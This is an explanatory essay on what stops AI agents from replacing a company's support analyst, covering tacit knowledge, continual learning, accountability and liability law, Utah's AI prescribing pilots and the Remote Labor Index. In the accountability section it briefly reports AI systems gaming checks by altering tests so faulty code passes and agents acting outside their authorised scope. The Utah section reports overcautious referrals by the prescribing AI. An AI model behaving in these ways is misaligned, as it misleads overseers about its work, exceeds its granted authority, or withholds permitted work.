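A new support analyst at the invoicing company doesn't know which engineer to ask about a fault or how hard she can push him, but an experienced one does. In her first months, she learns where information is kept, such as the refund limit in the handbook and the exceptions to it in an old email thread. She also learns who really makes decisions, which may differ from the organisation chart, and picks up unwritten standards, such as how blunt she can be with a client's accountant. Colleagues read her early replies and tell her what they would have changed.

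Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell; for instance, they can recognise a face without being able to say how. David Autor applied the idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Programmers can write instructions only for work whose rules somebody can state, so tacit knowledge (know-how that people have not written down and may be unable to state) long kept computers out of many jobs. Machine learning weakens this obstacle because a system can find patterns in examples without being given the rule, but it still needs the examples.

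The economist Gary Becker drew a different distinction in the 1960s, between general skills, which are useful to many employers, and firm-specific knowledge, which is useful in one organisation and worth little in another. The two distinctions overlap, as some of the analyst's knowledge shows:

| | Written down | Tacit |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful in many firms** | How sales tax works | Hearing that a caller is about to cancel |
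| **Useful in one firm** | The refund limit | Which engineer's "soon" means next month |

A model learns much of the general knowledge from public text, including some that is tacit, because the text contains many examples of people handling complaints. It can get the refund limit from company documents if it has access to them, but it can't learn from either source what a particular engineer means by "soon".

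### What does a firm lose when an employee goes?

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) reports that employer surveys usually put the cost of hiring and training a replacement at about one month of the worker's pay. The paper's own estimate, based on about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker died unexpectedly, is much higher.

Deaths are useful here because most other departures have causes that also affect the firm, such as falling sales. The researchers excluded workers who had been in hospital or had a long illness in the previous five years. They compared each firm with similar ones where nobody had died. Before the deaths, the two groups had followed parallel trends.

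After a worker died, the remaining workers at the firm earned about 0.6% more in the following year and were more likely to stay. If the firm could have immediately hired an equally good replacement at the going wage, the death would not have changed their pay. Their combined extra pay over five years was about €4,241 per firm, or 13% of the average deceased worker's annual earnings. Most of the gains went to people in the same occupation as the person who died. The effect was larger where few people in the local labour market had the same skills. When a manager or specialist died, workers in other occupations earned less, which suggests that their productivity had partly depended on that person.

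Jäger and colleagues used a model of wage-setting to convert these effects into a replacement cost of between 65% and 278% of annual salary. The low figure allows for the possibility that some of the extra pay was for longer hours. The support analyst earns about $44,800 a year, so one month's pay is about $3,700, while the German range would be roughly $29,000 to $124,000. Surveys cover recruitment and training, but the German estimate also includes the cost of keeping colleagues and the value of what the lost worker knew.

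Firm-specific knowledge is only part of this cost, since a firm may also struggle to find anyone with the right general skills. The records end in 2011 and cover firms with fewer than 30 employees, where one person's absence matters more. Still, a company that replaces an analyst with AI loses what she knew, and the AI must learn it or do without. If it can learn, the company might pay this cost only once, because an AI system doesn't resign and the company can copy it.

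### The continual-learning argument

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience gained while in use, after initial training. During training, developers normally adjust a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, and then stop changing them before customers use the model. Telling the model it did a good job in one conversation doesn't change how it behaves in the next.

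The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known case that AI's inability to learn as employees do keeps it out of jobs. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, but his main complaint was that he couldn't help them improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing for themselves what he and the audience liked.

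He compares the usual remedy, rewriting the model's instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student a note about it. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He concludes that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even though AI could do many of the subtasks.

A new employee who keeps learning can overtake an AI that starts out ahead but never improves. Suppose a new analyst closes 30 of her 50 weekly cases without help in her first month, and her weekly total rises by three each month. An AI that always closes 40 does better for the first four months, but she passes it in the fifth. If the AI closed 45 instead, she would pass it in the seventh. An AI that closed all 50 from the start would not need to learn, but that would be possible only if no case depended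 on facts it had to discover at the company.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that other weaknesses held AI back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, software agents often failed because they got confused, well before their lack of knowledge about the firm became the constraint. He also saw no fundamental difference between human learning and reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a model's weights according to whether its attempts succeed, but he thought AI was worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each attempt. Models have since become much better at single tasks, so they start at a higher level, but that doesn't in itself help them learn from a manager's corrections.

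### Can a model keep six months of work in view?

One proposed way to let a model learn on the job is to lengthen its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Models do learn from text in the window. Patel found that a model's suggestions improved after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. A window that could hold everything an employee sees in six months might remove the need to end the session.

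Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended this approach in a February 2026 interview with Patel, describing learning in context as like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-term. He pointed out that a million tokens (pieces of words) would take a person days or weeks to read. He said unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among the main complaints about coding agents, since a model can read at once what a new programmer takes months to absorb. Patel replied that code is unusual because it already contains so much of what a programmer needs to know.

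The analyst's records would be harder to fit. Suppose she handles 40 contacts a day, each with 400 words of messages and notes. Over 130 working days, that makes about 2.1 million words, or roughly 2.8 million tokens. That is almost three times what a million-token window can hold, and it doesn't include the company's internal messages or anything people said aloud.

A longer window also needs more computer memory, because the system stores intermediate results for the text it has read. Models may do worse on long inputs if developers trained them on shorter ones. Amodei regards both as engineering problems. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, doubts that storing ever more text is a good substitute for learning. He argues that people compress their experience, which helps them apply it to new cases.

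### Looking things up and taking notes

With retrieval, the AI doesn't have to read all of the company's records. It searches them and puts only the relevant passages in its context window. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how well retrieval works and whether adding written memory helps. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

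One experiment used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which another model plays the customer. The agent has to find the bank's rules among about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds only if the final entries in the bank's database are correct. With search alone, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% of attempts. Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. When the tasks' creators put the essential documents directly into the model's instructions, the best models they tested still succeeded only about 40% of the time.

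Tablan and colleagues then let the agent keep notes. After each failed attempt, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for what to do in that situation. In later conversations, it could search these rules as well as the bank's policies. Each task came up four times, and the customer's side of the conversation varied. Sonnet 5's overall success rate rose to 39.7%. It solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth, while the version without notes showed no upward trend.

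The kind of feedback mattered too. Mistral Large, a weaker model, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts with search alone and 10.3% when it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. It reached 17.0% with full corrections and 28.9% when it read Sonnet 5's notes. A new analyst can also benefit from a colleague's notes, but a company could give an AI's notes to every other agent at once.

These gains came from repeating the same tasks. In the first round, the agent did no better than the agent without notes, even though its memory held lessons from most of the earlier tasks by the time it reached the later ones. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each banking task depends on its own rule. The experiment gives no evidence that the agent got better at the job in general. Each version ran only once, and the feedback was unusually good, since real managers rarely supply a complete and correct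 list of actions after every failure.

Notes can also lose information. Patel found that after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condensed a session into a summary, it would reverse an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for the change. Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment in which this kind of summarizing lost 60% of the facts. Even a perfect note-taker would record only what it had noticed or been told, so it could still miss an unwritten arrangement such as one client's unusual payment date.

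### Training on a firm's data

A company can also have a developer further train a model on the company's records. This changes the model's weights, so it can pick up a style or habit that nobody has described.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) offers some of the best evidence that an AI system can learn the tacit knowledge a job requires. The call-centre study followed more than 5,000 support agents at a large software company as the company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The developer had trained the assistant on past conversations, labelled with their outcomes and whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

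Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents sped up little and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. This comparison gives a rough idea of how long people in this job keep improving on their own.

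The less skilled agents' messages also became more like those of the best agents. When the software temporarily stopped working, agents who had been using it still did better than before they had it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. The developer's system identified what the top performers did well from their conversations, so they didn't have to explain it.

The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 generation, so a current model might learn more. But people still did the job, so the study didn't measure how well the AI would have done it alone. The method also works better for habits that appear in thousands of conversations than for an arrangement that one client mentioned once. And it depends on experienced people producing good examples, so a company that dismissed all its analysts would have no new human examples when its product changed.

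Frequent retraining can also erase old abilities, because a neural network spreads its knowledge across the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts neural networks with the human brain, where one system stores new memories quickly and another changes slowly. Each retrained model also needs new performance and safety tests, which would be expensive to repeat every time a manager corrected a refund.

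Reinforcement learning could in principle let a model learn from results instead of examples, but it usually requires many attempts. Patel points out that a thousand copies of a model can practise on identical copies of a piece of software, whereas nobody can replay a court case or an election a thousand times. The support company can't replay its dealings with an angry client either. It could build simulated clients, but they would behave like the real one only if somebody already understood him. Greenblatt was more optimistic about Patel's own editing tasks, which he thought a model could learn with simple additional training and a little reinforcement learning.

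### Could the model keep learning while it works?

The most ambitious proposal is a model that updates itself during use, without a separate round of training. Google's Nested Learning research is one attempt at this. Some parts of the network change quickly to handle immediate context, others change slowly to keep stable patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. Google reported that its prototype, Hope, beat a standard model on language and reasoning tests.

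Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results don't solve forgetting. He also raised the practical objection that companies trust a model partly because its behavior stays the same, while one that keeps learning could treat users differently and create security problems. A support company that tested such a model's refund decisions in January couldn't assume that the tests still applied in June.

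An AI system that learns during use could also have an advantage that no employee has. Patel expects that copies of one model working in many jobs could pool what they learn. General skills would spread easily this way, but firm-specific knowledge would be useless to most other companies, and clients might object to sharing it.

AI company staff are more optimistic than Patel about how soon this will work. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In the February interview, Amodei was more cautious, saying there was a good chance of a solution within one or two years. He also thought AI could create most of its economic value without a solution. Patel expected companies to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought that matching human learning might take another five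 to ten years. These forecasts may differ partly because "continual learning" could mean either a product that remembers corrections or a system that learns like a good employee.

### Testing AI on a series of assignments

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) shows how far existing agents can get with fixed weights. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one job. In one task, the agent does the work of an engineer maintaining an old computer chip design. It lists the bug fixes that affect the design, measures one bug, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments use what the agent found in earlier ones. Agents could keep notes and reusable procedures throughout, and had to pass each assignment before seeing the next.

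The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the assignments with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% and passed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across the 17 systems, feedback and a second attempt added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

The share of complete tasks is low partly because failures accumulate. When Opus 5 had passed every earlier assignment in a task, it passed the second in 66% of cases, the third in 69%, the fourth in 85% and the fifth in 70%. It didn't get steadily worse as a task went on, although the later rates cover only the tasks that suited it. Grading was also strict, as an assignment had to meet every requirement on a checklist that averaged 27 items.

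The exam can't show how much the agents learned. The researchers didn't compare them with identical agents whose memory was erased before each task, a comparison they acknowledge is needed to isolate the value of retained knowledge. Feedback may have helped agents fix one piece of work without teaching them anything for the next. There are also no human scores. Given a second attempt, agents using the same six models averaged 28.2% in one harness and 16.8% in another. Better memory could explain some of that gap, but so could better handling of files and tools.

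### Onboarding as a product

AI companies now sell some of these remedies together. In February, OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier, a platform for running AI agents inside a company, and compared it to what employers do for new staff. Frontier connects agents to the company's databases, customer records and ticketing systems so they share the same business context. The agents build memories from past interactions, and managers can evaluate their work to help the agents improve. Each agent has its own identity and permissions.

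At the support company, Frontier could give an agent access to the billing records and a way to remember corrections. The agent would not automatically have access to what an analyst had agreed to over the phone. OpenAI claims that agents will learn what good work looks like, but it describes this learning as relying on memory and evaluation, and doesn't claim that the underlying model's weights change on the job.

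OpenAI also reports that agents cut the time to find the cause of a failed hardware test from about four hours to a few minutes. The announcement doesn't explain how this was measured or whether the agents' diagnoses were as accurate as those made without them. The figure also covers only one task and doesn't show whether an agent was better at the work after six months than in its first week. The independent *Continual Learning Exam* included OpenAI's Codex agent but not Frontier, so its results neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's claims about Frontier.

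OpenAI sends its own engineers to work with customers' teams as they build and run Frontier agents. A new analyst needs colleagues to show her the refund screen, but her employer doesn't normally need outside engineers to prepare for her arrival. At launch, Frontier was therefore still some way from offering a drop-in worker, even if its agents became useful once the engineers had finished.

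## Who is accountable when no employee does the work?

When a refund goes wrong, the support analyst's manager can ask her why she approved it, and can warn or dismiss her if the answer is bad. Accountability means being identifiable, answerable and open to sanction for the outcome of work, and an employee brings it to the job without anyone listing it as a task. Replacing the analyst with an AI agent would leave the manager with no employee to hold accountable for the refund, even if the agent had learned everything she knows.

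An accountable person has a legal identity, so she can sign a contract, and a court can order her to testify or pay damages. She has pay to lose and a reputation that future employers may ask about. In medicine, law and some other professions, she has a licence that a regulator can take away. She can answer questions afterwards, for example about a warning sign she noticed and ignored. An AI system can also produce an explanation, but that explanation may not match what led to the decision.

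Replacing the analyst with an AI changes less for the customer than for the company. Employers are generally liable for mistakes employees make in the course of their work, and they rarely recover the money from the employee. The company would pay for a wrong refund whether the analyst or the AI made the mistake, but it could no longer use the analyst's pay or career to encourage careful work.

### Why do sanctions make people careful?

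In principal-agent theory, a principal (here the employer) relies on an agent (the employee) whose effort the principal can't fully observe. This use of "agent" is much older than AI agents. A shortcut is a bad bet for the employee if:

p × L > g

Here *p* is the chance that the employer notices, *L* is what the employee then loses and *g* is what she gains from the shortcut. Suppose the analyst could save two hours a week, worth about $43 at her hourly wage, by closing complaints without investigating them. If her manager has a 5% chance of noticing, the penalty must cost her more than $861, or one week's pay, to deter her. Losing her job would usually cost much more, so the threat of dismissal can work even if the manager rarely checks.

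An AI system has no pay or career to lose, so *L* is zero however closely the company watches it. Training can still produce a system that takes shortcuts, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes, even though the system has no desire to finish early. In 2026 some AI agents acted outside their authorised scope, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who should be responsible. A company can correct or switch off a faulty system, but it can't rely on that prospect to make the system careful.

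Sanctions also compensate people for harm. In 1986, the legal scholar Steven Shavell described the "judgment-proof problem", in which someone who can't pay for the damage they cause has too little reason to prevent it. An AI system that owns nothing is an extreme case. The risk therefore moves to the company that uses the system or the supplier that sells it, both of which respond to financial losses. Bearing the loss gives the company a reason to limit what the system can do, or the supplier a reason to make it more reliable. Neither controls the whole risk, because the supplier knows more about the model and the company knows more about its own customers and software.

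### Who pays for an AI system's mistake?

The best-known ruling on this involved a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule, and the airline refused to pay.

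In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

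This decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, not a court, as Business Law Today points out, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. Rivers also found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes that defence for some kinds of harm. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If the company fails to disclose evidence, a court can presume the product was defective unless the company proves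 otherwise.

A firm that sells someone else's AI under its own brand can be liable too, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). When courts decide whether a product is defective, they will also consider its ability to keep learning after deployment, so a supplier may be held liable for behaviour that a system learns while in use.

The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. By June, only Hungary had done so, and about a third of member states had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

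This law would do little for the invoicing company's clients, because only natural persons can claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it also covers harm to people but not lost money. A small business that lost money through an AI's billing error would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary national law. Contracts can put the loss on the customer. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client.

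The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill gaps in the ordinary rules but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed strict liability for software, but its consultation runs until January 2027 and the government has not decided whether to legislate.

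### When does the law require a person?

Liability rules determine who pays for harm, but a company willing to pay can still let AI do the work. Other rules require a person to take part. For example, US state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs, and a doctor must sign most radiology reports.

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made reasonable enquiries into its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT, and the other had signed the filing without checking the cases. They stood by the cases even after the court questioned them. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI but held them responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Other courts have since imposed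 similar penalties.

California now also limits the professional work AI can do. A new law prohibits lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. Another bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

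California's best-known new AI law for workplaces, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers managers' decisions. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers don't yet know exactly when this duty applies.

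In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments. The new law doesn't stop the invoicing company from replacing its analysts with AI. Starting in January 2027, a related law requires more disclosure, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. If automation causes a mass layoff that already requires notice, the notice must identify the job functions the employer is automating.

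The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring or credit scoring. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them must assign the oversight to competent people. Ordinary customer support generally falls outside this category. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

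### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

Utah has set aside the requirement for a licensed person in a pilot launched in January 2026. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, but the AI can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every AI renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 they review every renewal afterwards. They then review only 5–10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would probably take longer to reach.

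Under the agreement, the state also will not enforce its licensing rules against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber for AI renewals and who has no direct contact with the patient. This largely removes the risk to the licence of the doctor named on the prescription.

Patients keep any existing right to sue Doctronic. The company accepts full responsibility for monitoring the system and must cover claims against the state agencies involved. But Michelle Mello of Stanford argues that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A patient's right to sue doesn't settle what standard of care a court would apply to software that prescribes.

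Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had launched. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern, and the state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board wanted Utah to suspend the pilot, but the state kept it running and removed two drugs from it.

In July, Doctronic expected to fully automate prescription renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But doctors were still approving every renewal in October, according to Origo's Hungarian article *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). So after nine months, the pilot had tested AI recommendations but not AI prescribing without prior review.

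In a second Utah pilot, Nolla Health's AI has chosen first-time acne treatments from eight creams and other topical medicines since 5 October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. The company met the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

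### How much work can one person sign for?

One person could sign for the work of many AI agents, so a company doesn't need a separate accountable person for each. If checking the work takes a fraction *c* of the time needed to do it, one signatory can cover at most 1/*c* workers' output.

The table applies this to the invoicing company's six analysts, whose listed tasks take 198 hours a week in total. It assumes AI does all these tasks and a person checks everything. The last column adds the team's 42 unlisted hours and divides by a 40-hour week.

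| Checking time as a share of working time (*c*) | Most workers' output one person can cover | Hours of checking a week | Full-time posts still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 1.3 |

If the signatory must also redo a share *f* of the work herself, the limit falls to 1 ÷ (*c* + *f*). If *c* and *f* are both 0.1, she can cover five workers' output instead of ten.

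*c* also varies between tasks. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a cited case exists, but finding out whether the AI missed a better one may take as long as the original research. An analyst can check a refund amount in seconds, but she may have to repeat the investigation to know whether the AI found the right cause.

In Utah, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

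Suppose that checking a recommended renewal takes a doctor a quarter as long as handling the request herself, and that a referred case takes the usual time. Her workload, measured in ordinary renewals, would then be:

| Arrangement | Work per 1,000 requests | Requests covered, compared with working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor checks every recommended renewal | 280 + (720 × 0.25) = 460 | 2.2 times as many |
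| Doctor checks 10% of them | 280 + (72 × 0.25) = 298 | 3.4 times as many |
| Doctor checks 10%, and the AI makes no overcautious referrals | 193 + (81 × 0.25) = 213 | 4.7 times as many |

Even with no checking, the original referrals would limit her to about 3.6 times as many requests. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz imagines AI letting doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today. For renewals, that would require far fewer referrals as well as less checking.

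Less checking also lets more mistakes through. At these rates, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would be approved for automatic renewal when a doctor would have wanted more information. These renewals would not necessarily harm patients. But the doctors judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so the 91% agreement rate may not reflect problems the AI never asked about.

### Access, records and insurance

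Companies can reduce the need for checking by limiting what an agent can do. The invoicing company might let its AI issue refunds of up to $50 and send larger ones to a person. The company should also give the agent its own login, as OpenAI's Frontier platform does. If the agent used an analyst's login, the company's records would list the agent's decisions as hers.

Records can partly replace questioning an employee. Doctronic must log every decision point in its system, and pharmacists can see that a prescription renewal came from AI. A complete log may be more reliable than an employee's memory of a refund from six months ago, but it can't show what the AI agent failed to look for.

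Outside auditors can look for weaknesses that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Third-party testers tried to misuse Doctronic's prescription renewal system and found possible vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in roughly the first three months, although doctors were reviewing every renewal at the time.

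Insurance can cover the losses that remain. Suppose the invoicing company's AI issues 10,000 refunds a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong, at an average cost of $40 per mistake. The expected loss is $2,000 a month. Paying an analyst to spend one minute checking each refund would cost about $3,590 a month, so the company would do better to accept the losses or pay an insurer a little more than $2,000 to cover them. If each mistake cost $400, the expected loss would be $20,000 and checking would be worthwhile, provided it caught at least 18% of the errors.

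Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a doctor, Becker's Hospital Review reports. So at least one insurer will cover a narrow medical task. A whole job is harder to price because its possible mistakes are harder to list in advance. Copies of one AI system can also make the same mistake at the same time. A hundred analysts are unlikely to misread the same refund rule on the same day, but a faulty update could make every copy of an agent do so. Insurers find such losses harder to spread than independent ones.

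### Which requirements would survive better AI?

Some of the reasons for keeping a person in charge are legal and others are only customary. More reliable AI would affect them differently:

| Requirement | Basis | Likely effect of more reliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| A company answers for what its chatbot tells customers | Law | The duty remains but costs less |
| A licensed professional authorises a prescription | Law, waived for Utah's pilots | More states may allow exceptions |
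| A lawyer answers for a court filing | Court rules | The duty probably remains, with faster checking |
| People oversee high-risk AI in the EU | Law, from December 2027 at the earliest | The duty remains, but people intervene less often |
| A person corroborates a dismissal based primarily on AI in California | Law, from July 2027 | Little change unless lawmakers amend it |
| A person checks routine support replies | Mostly custom | Companies check a smaller sample |
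| A named manager answers for a team's work | Mostly custom | One manager can cover more agents |

A more reliable AI doesn't automatically make checking faster. A doctor who must review every prescription renewal needs about as long to approve a correct one whether the AI is right 91% or 99.9% of the time. She saves time when regulators or employers let her check only a sample. Checking everything may also work less well as mistakes become rare, since people struggle to stay alert for errors they almost never see. Radiologists who relied too much on early detection software may have had a similar problem.

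Rules that exist mainly to prevent errors are the most likely to weaken. Utah, for example, plans to reduce review in phases as evidence accumulates. California's rule on dismissals also gives an employee a human decision-maker to whom she can object, which a more accurate system wouldn't provide.

Most of the support analyst's work has little such legal protection. Her employer must answer for wrong information and broken contracts, but in most places it doesn't need a licensed person to reply to billing questions. If mistakes became rare and cheap enough, the company could let one manager answer for all of its support agents.

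## How often do AI agents complete whole pieces of remote work?

A company can let one manager answer for many AI agents only if most of their work is good enough to use. Exposure scores measure only how much time raters think AI would save, so some researchers have given agents whole assignments and compared the results with professional work. The best agents' scores in these tests range from 15.8% to over 70%, and much of the difference comes from which assignments the researchers chose and how they graded the work.

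### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed the index with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. The researchers got most of the projects by paying experienced freelancers on Upwork for samples of past work.

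Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished work. One project is to make a 3D model and new pictures of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 hours. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

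An agent receives the brief, the files and an instruction not to ask questions. Three graders then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which most graders consider the agent's version at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues found that grading with detailed checklists often didn't work, because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. The graders therefore judge the work as a whole, and they forgive small flaws in the agent's version if the professional's has similar ones.

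The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they graded accurately, because almost all of the early attempts failed. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of attempts would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. The researchers re-examined every attempt that the graders had accepted, and when they regraded attempts at 50 randomly chosen projects, they found no good work that the graders had rejected.

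### What the index leaves out

The researchers kept only projects that one person could finish alone, without contacting the client, and that graders could assess immediately in a web browser. This rules out tutoring, project management, customer service and search-engine optimisation, which takes months to show results. The index therefore excludes the support analyst's occupation and most of the coordination work in other jobs. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work.

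Other exclusions make the index harder. The researchers left out content writing because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would have revealed little. They also left out most legal work to protect clients' privacy. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A score of 15.8% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 15.8% of remote work, or even of freelance work on Upwork.

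### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the researchers released the index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models, and the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 15.8%.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
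| Claude Opus 4.6 (by February 2026) | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, slightly above the figure the Center for AI Safety now publishes. By either figure, Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8.

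Many of the first agents' failures were basic. About 18% of their submissions had corrupted or unusable files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were poor quality. One agent made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents did best at tasks such as separating a singer's voice from the music, making logos and coding interactive charts. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so it mostly succeeded on cheap projects.

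The newer models' mistakes can be harder to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs still looked unprofessional. The Center for AI Safety displays three of Fable 5's submissions and considers none of them acceptable as finished work.

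The agents also had much better tools in July, including over 30 professional programs and, when necessary, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticised each submission, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out. The original tests had a budget of up to $30 per project, although the agents spent only $2.34 on average, and some sessions had a default limit of one hour. The July tests allowed 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

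These changes make the test more like real use, but they also mean that only part of the sixfold rise comes from better models. But better tools weren't enough by themselves. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the testers had already added software and extended the time limit before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored under 4%.

The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still lists Fable 5 first and has no scores for later models such as Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so the 15.8% may understate what the best agents can now do.

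### What is a 16% success rate worth?

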